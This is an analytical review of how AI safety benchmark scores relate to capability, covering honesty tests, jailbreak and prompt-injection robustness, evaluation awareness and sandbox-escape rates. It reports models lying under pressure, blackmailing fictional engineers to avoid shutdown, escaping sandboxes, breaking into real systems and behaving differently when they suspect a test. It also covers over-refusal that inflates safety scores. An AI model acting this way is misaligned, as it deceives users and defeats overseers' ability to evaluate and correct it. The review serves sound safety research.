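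The choice of models can also make a large difference, especially in small samples. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores among seven models, but almost none among 18.

Correlations can also change as models improve. The forum post says that TruthfulQA was less correlated with scale among weaker models, and reasonably predicts that the same could happen with sycophancy. This makes the advice harder to follow. A researcher who chose to work on sycophancy in 2024 because more capable models were more sycophantic might find a few years later that scale was reducing it.

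### The verdict on alignment theory

Ren and colleagues also use their results to argue against alignment theory. For several areas, they present arguments for and against working on the problem, then use the correlations to determine how distinct it is from capability. They conclude that verbal arguments predict these correlations poorly and that researchers should rely on measurement instead.

The study's best evidence comes from adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. One argument holds that this is separate from general ability because it concerns rare cases. The argument seems to apply equally to AdvGLUE, which adds typing errors and misleading phrases to ordinary language questions, and to jailbreak tests, in which an attacker tries to get a model to help with something harmful. Yet AdvGLUE had a correlation of 65.5% with capability, while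 human-written jailbreaks had one of −31.4%. The ordinary questions that AdvGLUE builds on already had a correlation of 61.7%, so these changes hadn't made the test any more independent of capability.

Other results are more favorable to verbal reasoning. The researchers skipped the debate about weapons because they correctly thought the negative correlation was obvious. Their distinction between knowing what is ethical and tending to act ethically also fits the results for ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy. In addition, they wrote or selected the arguments themselves and didn't count how often alignment theorists' predictions turned out to be wrong. The evidence supports checking verbal arguments against data, but it is too limited to show that the whole tradition does more harm than good.

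Many of the disputed arguments also concern systems much more capable than any in the study. One is that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its goals do, so that it competently pursues the wrong thing. A correlation across 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier can hardly settle that. Ren and colleagues reply that if such dangers will persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks do not measure them. This is a good criticism of the benchmarks, but working out what a better one should measure is still necessary, and much of that work is conceptual.

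*The Sweet Lesson* suggests that theorists could work out what a safety method should achieve with unlimited computing power, while experimenters check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions. For debate, a theorist might try to prove that honest arguments win when both sides have enough time, while an experimenter tests whether training produces debaters who behave as the proof requires.

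## Later comparisons across models, 2025 to 2026

Since the 2024 study, researchers have compared safety scores across newer models and many more tests. Some safety scores still correlate strongly with general capability, but the size and even the direction of the correlation can depend on how a test handles failure, how researchers score it and which models they include.

Desai and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 56 benchmarks on 53 chat models. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and four that gave unreliable rankings. They grouped the other 48 by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. If these labels are accurate, two bias tests should give more similar rankings of the models than a bias test and a maths test do.

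Tests of the same capability agreed fairly consistently, but many pairs of refusal tests or bias tests had correlations near zero or below. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other kinds of safety test. The average difference was small, at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the direction of the correlation. The privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores had strong negative correlations with capability, so more capable models tended to look less safe on those tests.

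One of the unsafe-behaviour tests was WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge from the 2024 study. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. The model's score therefore depends on both its knowledge and how often it refuses, which makes WMDP harder to interpret for newer models.

Desai and colleagues also split the models into those released before October 2024 and later ones. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, so older, weaker models don't explain the findings. However, the sample included none of the flagship models of late 2026.

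### Labels and scoring

BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, may measure reasoning more than bias. Ignoring direction, its accuracy score's average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. On the ambiguous questions, a model may give the stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

The half of BBQ in which the story contains the answer may explain much of BBQ's link to capability, since the 2024 study found a strong positive correlation only there. The label matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

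In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender. A model scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger gaps, which could explain why this fairness score falls as knowledge rises.

Two tests can also agree because they have the same format. In an extreme case, the instructions for a test called bAbI required one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those questions. Desai and colleagues dropped bAbI from their analysis, but milder problems of this kind could affect other tests.

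To measure the effect of format, they compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests in three formats: multiple choice, short answers checked against a key, and free answers graded by another AI model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between AI-graded tests and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict similar rankings.

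That last result is weaker than it looks, because all the AI-graded tests in this comparison were refusal tests and all but one of the refusal tests were AI-graded, so the two categories were nearly the same. The exception, a multiple-choice test, did rank models more like the other multiple-choice tests. The bias tests provide better evidence. For example, BBQ's gender and race scores tended to agree with each other much more than BBQ's gender score agreed with gender scores from other tests. Across the bias tests, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for different groups on the same test than for the same group on different tests.

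Part of the correlation between safety and capability scores may come from a shared test format. A multiple-choice ethics test and a multiple-choice science exam both require a model to choose one option and write its letter correctly. If the ethics test had models advise a worried friend instead, the correlation might be lower. Similarly, a free-text refusal test may look independent of capability partly because most capability tests have a different format.

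Even with the same questions and the same answers, the choice of score can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues showed this with R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. They scored the answers of 20 models in several ways and compared the results with MMLU, the exam-style test of general knowledge:

| Way of scoring R-Judge | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
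|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | +0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | Being right about both safe and unsafe records | +0.71 |
| Specificity | Recognising that harmless records are harmless | +0.16 |

The first row could be cited as evidence that R-Judge is really a capability test, and the last row as evidence that it isn't. The official score, F1, is also flawed because it can rank a program that labels every record unsafe, without reading any of them, above models that can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, the program's F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

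Tests with different designs sometimes agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes, with a separate test of harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the correlation gives reason to think they capture something real, but not that either measures safety in general.

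### More than one kind of safety

A single safety score can also hide trade-offs between different kinds of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 chat models to eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory comes from the design of human exams. In the paper's version, the chance that a model gives the safe answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where θ is the model's level, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals *b*, the chance is 50%.

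The researchers estimated each model's level on each benchmark and looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Refusal strictness is the clearest example of why a single safety score isn't enough. Scores on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on the similar SORRY-Bench. But both had negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that only look harmful. Desai and colleagues found the same negative relationship in a different set of models, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer can therefore raise several safety scores by making a model refuse more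 of everything, without making it more capable or better at judging harm.

The three factors also correspond to how the tests are graded. The four refusal tests use language models as graders, the two contextual-harm tests use a search for set phrases, and the two truthfulness tests use other kinds of trained scorer. Some of the separation between the factors may therefore come from the graders rather than the models' behaviour. Grading can't explain everything, though, since OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with the other refusal tests despite having the same kind of grader.

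### When competence counts as safety

Some tests give a model credit for safety only if it also completes the task. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on writing plans for robots. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans reach the goal, but only the second is safe. The model is given the child's location but has to infer the danger. A program checks the plan step by step, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

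Zhang and colleagues measured three rates:

- Feasibility, *F*, is the share of plans that reach the goal.
- Safety, *S*, is the share that reach the goal without triggering any danger.
- Safety intention, *SI*, is the share that avoid danger when the program overlooks mistakes that would stop the plan from working, such as forgetting to open the drawer.

By definition, *S* equals *F* multiplied by the share of workable plans that are safe. If workable plans are about as likely to avoid danger as plans in general, then *S* is roughly *F* × *SI*. Across the 23 models, *F* × *SI* explained 99% of the variance in *S*, and the fitted line was *S* = −0.040 + 1.035(*F* × *SI*).

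Suppose that a developer improves a model's planning but leaves its caution alone, so that feasibility rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while safety intention stays at 0.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Safety intention | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plans that work and are safe | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Plans that work and are dangerous | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Plans that don't work | 0.60 | 0.10 |

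The safety rate has more than doubled, although the model is no more careful than before. The share of dangerous plans that a robot could carry out has also more than doubled. Reporting only the safety rate would accurately describe a real improvement but omit an equally large new danger.

Zhang and colleagues compared 18 open models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points and safety by 12.0, but safety intention rose by only 4.5. Subtracting the safety increase from the feasibility increase shows that the share of plans that were workable but dangerous rose by 14.8 points, faster than the 12.0-point rise for workable plans that were safe.

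This shows how a safety score can improve with capability while one source of danger grows. It doesn't prove that a robot with a larger model would do more harm in a real home, because a plan that breaks down halfway can also hurt someone, and a person who has to do the job instead may have an accident.

Three commercial models were notably more cautious. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, reached a safety intention of 81.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 71.6%. No open model exceeded 57%, even with extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a commercial model, scored only 50.3%, so neither extended reasoning nor being commercial guaranteed a high score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods matter more than scale, but three models are too few to show which methods work.

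Better planning can hardly raise the safety score of a model that already plans almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for more than 28%. Among the five models that produced workable plans for at least 90% of tasks, the safe share of those plans ranged from 48.2% to 81.4%. Scores on a test like this may track capability closely among weak models but much less closely among strong ones.

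Other tests count incompetence as safety. In AgentHarm, an agent that attempts a harmful task gets credit for any part it fails to complete. Wang and colleagues ranked 18 models on three agent-safety tests, and Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, although it was one of the weakest on graduate-level science. It also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to finish the harmful tasks.

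Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, found a similar problem among 27 models built for particular countries. They tested jailbreaks based on local crimes and customs, such as a fraud involving the large deposits that South Korean tenants pay. The less often a model gave in to the attacks, the more often it tended to give irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). Some negative correlation is inevitable, because a reply can't be both a successful attack and nonsense. But of the seven models that gave in to fewer than 35% of attacks, four produced more nonsense than proper refusals. The French model CroissantLLM gave in to only 8% of attacks, but did little better than guessing on a general knowledge test.

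A weak model looks unsafe in the robot test because its plans don't work, and safe in some jailbreak tests because its answers don't make sense. A more capable model avoids both failures, so its robot score tends to rise and its jailbreak score may fall, even if it is just as willing to cause harm.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove competence from the comparison in *PropensityBench*. They gave each model two tools that could complete the same task, one safe and one harmful, and warned it about the consequences of using the harmful one. They then made the safe tool fail every time and sent messages that put the model under growing pressure, such as from a deadline or a financial loss. They recorded how often the model switched to the harmful tool.

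The rate at which models chose the harmful tool ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with general capability was about 0.10, so more capable models were, if anything, very slightly more likely to choose that tool. When asked whether they were allowed to use it, the models correctly answered "no" over 99% of the time, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their choices.

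This is good evidence that a propensity can be largely separate from capability when a test doesn't reward competence. However, capability was measured by LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes between answers and so partly reflect which answers people enjoy reading. The propensity scores also depended on wording. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the same warning, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

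### How the choice of models changes the result

Wang and colleagues measured general capability by combining MMLU with GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and compared it with three kinds of behaviour. In every row of the table, a positive correlation means that the more capable models did better:

| Behaviour | First sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not measured |
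| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

In the first sample, more capable models were better at the job but tended to behave worse in scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. The difference between capability's correlations with these two results was fairly stable. It was 1.00 across the 20 models with both results (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48).

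The negative correlation itself was much less certain. Its interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09 in the first sample and from −0.54 to +0.22 in the larger one, so both included zero. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation was +0.07. The pattern may not hold for newer models, or it may always have been weak or absent. The change between the samples was too uncertain to tell which.

Small samples can easily produce strong correlations by chance. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, their rank correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is about 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm among seven models, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random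 groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Even 18 models is a small sample when several come from the same company. Leaving out one company at a time gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39. A researcher with only seven models could easily have published an explanation for a spurious pattern.

A few unusual models can have the same effect. Choi and colleagues also tested whether ten leading models could detect cultural mistakes, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. Across all ten, the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks detected fewer mistakes, with a correlation of −0.74. But two of the three models with published weights did very badly on both tests. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was only −0.27 and could easily have been chance.

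The company that made a model can matter more to its safety scores than its capability does. Wang and colleagues found that, among three models with similar capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided harm in 99% of decisions in the blackmail and leak scenarios, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%. After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between companies accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leak scores and 57% in the jailbreak scores.

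Within companies, the average correlation between capability and safety was near zero, at −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. But companies differed widely. In the blackmail and leak scenarios, the correlation was +0.71 among Anthropic's models and +0.59 among OpenAI's, but −0.90 among Alibaba's Qwen models and −1.00 among Mistral's. Each company had only four to eight models in this analysis. Mistral had four, and two unrelated rankings of four models will be exact opposites one time in 24.

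The differences between companies suggest that capability alone doesn't determine how safely a model behaves. They are consistent with developers' training choices mattering a great deal, but they don't show which choices matter. Companies also differ in their data, customers and release dates. In addition, MMLU and GPQA don't measure skill at planning or using tools.

### Risk, behaviour outside tests and cause

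None of these comparisons measures overall risk, because they leave out how widely people use each model and how much damage each failure does. If every o3-mini user switched to DeepSeek V3, there could be far more blackmail and leaking, but the correlations would stay the same.

The scores also may not fully apply outside the tests, as Yu and colleagues warned in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. Even a small change in the setting can affect them. Choi and colleagues compared short questions that focused on a cultural mistake with longer requests in which the same mistake was a minor detail. The ten leading models noticed it 83.2% of the time in the short questions, but only 49.9% in the longer requests. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 84.9% and 83.9% on the short questions, but 64.4% and 25.4% on the longer requests.

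A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When a model became more cautious on only some questions, its pattern of answers was unusual enough for their method to catch at least 80% of cases, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that becomes more cautious on every question can still produce a normal pattern. To detect this change, an evaluator needs an earlier measurement of the same model, but that won't help if the model was already behaving differently for tests.

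These correlations, like those in the 2024 study, can't prove cause and effect, because stronger models may also have had more safety training. Newer models may also have learned from published discussions of an old test. Adjusting for exam scores doesn't remove either problem.

A few results in the robot study come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because they compare a version of a model that reasons at length with one of the same size that doesn't. For DeepSeek V3.2, extended reasoning raised feasibility by 47.8 points and safety by 37.4, so the share of plans that were both workable and dangerous rose by 10.4 points. In two pairs of Qwen models, the reasoning version planned worse, with feasibility lower by 9.2 points in one pair and 21.8 in the other. Safety scores also fell, by 4.9 and 12.5 points, but so did the share of plans that were both workable and dangerous, by 4.3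 and 9.3 points.

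## Experiments that change one thing at a time

Models differ in many ways, so comparisons between them can't show what caused a gap in their safety scores. An experiment on a single model can rule out most possible causes. Suppose researchers give one model the same questions twice and let it think for longer the second time. Its knowledge and safety training are the same in both runs, so any difference in scores too large to be chance must come from the extra thinking.

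The drawback is that the conclusion is narrower. Longer thinking is only one way to make a model more capable, and a result for one model may not hold for a larger one. But unlike correlations, these experiments can test whether a particular capability gain causes a particular safety gain.

### More time to think

Developers can let a reasoning model write out more steps before it answers, which takes more inference-time compute (the computing power a model uses while answering). In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the extra reasoning makes models harder to trick. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and changed only how much the models reasoned, with no extra training against the attacks.

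In the simplest tests, a model had to solve a maths problem while an attacker controlled part of the text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The model's instructions told it to ignore that part. Attackers succeeded more often when they put in more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort, their success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. In another test, the model looked for an answer on a web page where someone had planted hostile instructions. The attacks stopped working in most settings when the model thought for long enough.

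Forty human testers then tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers also tried each successful attack at the other four levels.

| Level of thinking | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

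Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the improvement wasn't steady, and the testers still succeeded.

This is some of the best evidence for safety via capabilities. The same setting that makes the model better at maths also makes it harder to trick, whereas many earlier defences made models worse at ordinary work. The result also complicates the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, which found that models with more training compute tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks. A model can become more capable through more training or more thinking, and the two may affect the same safety property differently.

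But longer reasoning didn't help against every attack. An AI attacker that could reword a harmful request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. The attacker usually removed any sign of bad intent, and OpenAI's rules often allowed the model to answer the reworded question. That may be a fair defence of the model, but it isn't very reassuring about misuse, since a human criminal can also leave out the reason for asking.

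The researchers list four things a model needs to respond safely under attack: the ability to tell instructions from other text, rules about what it may do, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that thinking helps with the last, but someone still has to provide the other three.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open models and found a similar pattern. It varied the thinking allowance from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. More thinking made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused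 about 70% of them at every allowance.

Wu and colleagues think the first gain came mostly from their prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore any other instructions. With more time, a model was more likely to notice that rule and follow it.

Companies often hide a model's reasoning from users, but some models show it. When the researchers counted forbidden material anywhere in the reasoning as a failure, the effect reversed and more thinking made the results worse. The score of one model, R1-Qwen-14B, on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

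If each token has the same small chance *p* of revealing something forbidden, the chance that *L* tokens reveal it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. When *p* is 0.01%, this chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A model that mentions a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it may have done no harm, but one that writes out a password in its reasoning has leaked it to anyone who can read that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models use tools while they reason and can take a harmful action before they answer.

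*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) helps explain why the benefits vary so much. It reports that extra thinking adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. Even light training on examples of attacks increased the benefit of further thinking. So thinking time seems to work best as an addition to safety training. If a developer used it as a substitute, the models most in need of protection would benefit least.

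None of these experiments measured overall risk. The clearest gains were against outsiders trying to hijack a model that was working for someone else, and the weakest were against users who wanted harmful help themselves. Defenders of capability research most need gains against such misuse, because that is where greater capability adds the most danger.

### What a model believes and what it says under pressure

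Honesty is hard to test because a false answer can be either a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by questioning the same model with and without pressure to lie. Several of these researchers, including Ren, also worked on the 2024 study.

Suppose a model is writing publicity for a zoo, and its instructions encourage it to say that visitors can see a living mammoth. The researchers record what it writes. They also ask it three times, in a neutral setting, whether the zoo has living mammoths, and because this is a yes-or-no matter, they ask two related questions as well. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat those answers as the model's belief. The model has lied if its publicity contradicts that belief, even if the belief is wrong. If the model believes the zoo has a mammoth and says so, it is inaccurate but honest.

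Another AI model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims. When people checked 150 examples, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When GPT-4o was later asked, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases.

"The MASK Benchmark: Disentangling Honesty From Accuracy in AI Systems" tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models whose results it lists, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

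The negative figure could arise even if larger models were no more willing to lie, because MASK never counts a model as lying if it has no consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the questions and a large model on 90%, and each lies on half of those questions. The small model then lies on 25% of all the questions and the large one on 45%. In a forum post also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say that other versions of their measure gave weaker but still negative correlations. They are confident that honesty did not improve with scale in their sample, but not that it got worse.

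Changes to a single model had clearer effects. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points and of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. Adjusting the models' internal activity towards honest answers raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. Both methods improved honesty without increasing the model's size, but neither came close to eliminating lies.

Longer thinking had mixed effects on honesty scores. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking that uses 500 unpublished questions, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an honesty score of 72.3 without its thinking mode and 82.1 with it. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7, 48.9 and 46.8 at its low, medium and high settings, differences within the margins of error. Extra reasoning can help a model detect that its answer would mislead someone, but it may also help the model work out how to follow its instructions.

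Some newer models do much better. The top score in the ranking is 96.3. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scored 95.3, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4 at 87.9. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 95.4% for that model, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Progress hasn't been steady, however. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

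Results from xAI fit the original researchers' view that honesty depends more on design and later training than on scale. Its programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied in 71.9% of cases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that this exceeded the company's own limit of 50%. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training this later model to be honest reduced deception.

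High MASK honesty scores also need caution because the score is the share of examples without a lie, which includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief. Scale Labs puts the share of such responses at roughly 25% to 35%, depending on the model. In the original study, no model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, even though the model that lied least did so in only about 27%. A developer could raise the score by making a model dodge awkward questions, which would prevent some lies but wouldn't give users the truth. The question writers also aimed to catch particular 2024 models lying, so later models may score higher for reasons unrelated to honesty.

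### Training for the test and training for reasons

Safety training can also raise a score without improving behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) investigated this after earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Its main test combined three scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

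The researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples in which an AI did not take the opportunity to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced examples from the same kind of scenario, but gave the AI hidden instructions that led it to explain its ethical reasons. They removed those instructions before training, so the model saw only the better answers. In a third approach, they used quite different material, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice.

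| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

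The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison. Both sets of examples showed an AI behaving well in the same kind of situation, and the difference in results was similar when the researchers used 8,000 examples from each set. The explanations therefore seem to account for most of the difference.

The last two rows look equally good on the test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of bad behaviour. In that audit, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A developer who relied only on the test could easily have chosen the wrong method.

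The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The low blackmail rate was accurate but no longer a good sign of how the model would behave elsewhere.

It is less clear why the advice worked, because it differed from the other examples in subject, format and preparation. One follow-up removed only the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1% to 19%. The quality of the advice evidently mattered more than the examples being about advice.

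Other training material that didn't resemble the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety exercises, the model improved slightly faster on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios.

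This makes it harder to attribute good behaviour to capability. The experiments in the table started from the same model, and training on 3 million tokens of advice probably added little to its knowledge of science or programming, yet its misbehaviour on the test fell by more than 20 percentage points. But the researchers worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and they warn that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

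### Models that recognise a test

Even a separate audit can mislead if the model recognises that it is probably being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has tended to rise with capability in Anthropic's recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from the company's automated audits. Investigators examined each model's internal activity, and an AI judge decided whether signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

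These figures come from four models from one company, so they have the usual weakness of comparisons across models. cheema also finds Anthropic's wording unclear about how common evaluation awareness is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

We can know how often a model recognises a test without knowing how that changes its behaviour. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it made it better or worse. To measure this, researchers would need to keep the task the same and change only whether the model thinks it is a test. They might suppress the internal signs of recognition and rerun the task, or add and remove clues that make the task look artificial. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' imitation of test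 awareness can't isolate this effect, because they also told the models to be cautious.

The direction of the effect isn't obvious. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but it may take more risks if it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave it access to the real internet and it broke into real systems.

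### The fall from 39% to 3%

Anthropic's sandbox results show why it matters to change one thing at a time. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Claude does routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives results that probably come from this test. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

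At face value, this is a twelvefold improvement as the models became more capable. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

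To see how the two findings fit together, let *q* be the share of scenarios in which a model takes the situation for a test. Let *t* be how often it misbehaves in those scenarios, and *u* how often it misbehaves in the rest. The rate that a tester sees is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*u*. Very different models can produce the same 3.1%:

| Explanation (invented numbers) | Takes it for a test (*q*) | Misbehaves when it does (*t*) | Misbehaves when it doesn't (*u*) | Rate the tester sees |
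|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better conduct | 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Better recognition of tests | 92% | 0% | 39% | 3.1% |
| Both | 69% | 0% | 10% | 3.1% |

The model in the first row has really improved. The model in the second still misbehaves 39% of the time when it doesn't notice the test, but it usually notices. In real use, a model would have less reason to suspect a test, so *u* matters most, and the tester can't work out *u* from the 3.1% score.

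The published awareness figures at least set upper limits on *u*. The most worrying assumption consistent with good test results is that Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it takes a situation for a test. Under that assumption, if it takes 96% of the sandbox scenarios for tests, all its misbehaviour falls in the other 4%, and *u* could be as high as 3.1/4, or about 78%. The low sandbox rate would then provide almost no reassurance. If the share is instead 43%, as in Anthropic's audits, *u* can't be higher than 3.1/57, or about 5.4%, which would still be far below Mythos 5's 39%.

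Neither figure comes from the sandbox test, and they measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that this doesn't matter and behave as usual, so the 96% may greatly overstate how often suspicion changes behaviour. The 43% is closer to the figure required for the calculation, because it counts cases in which awareness was connected to a choice. However, the judge may have missed some of these cases.

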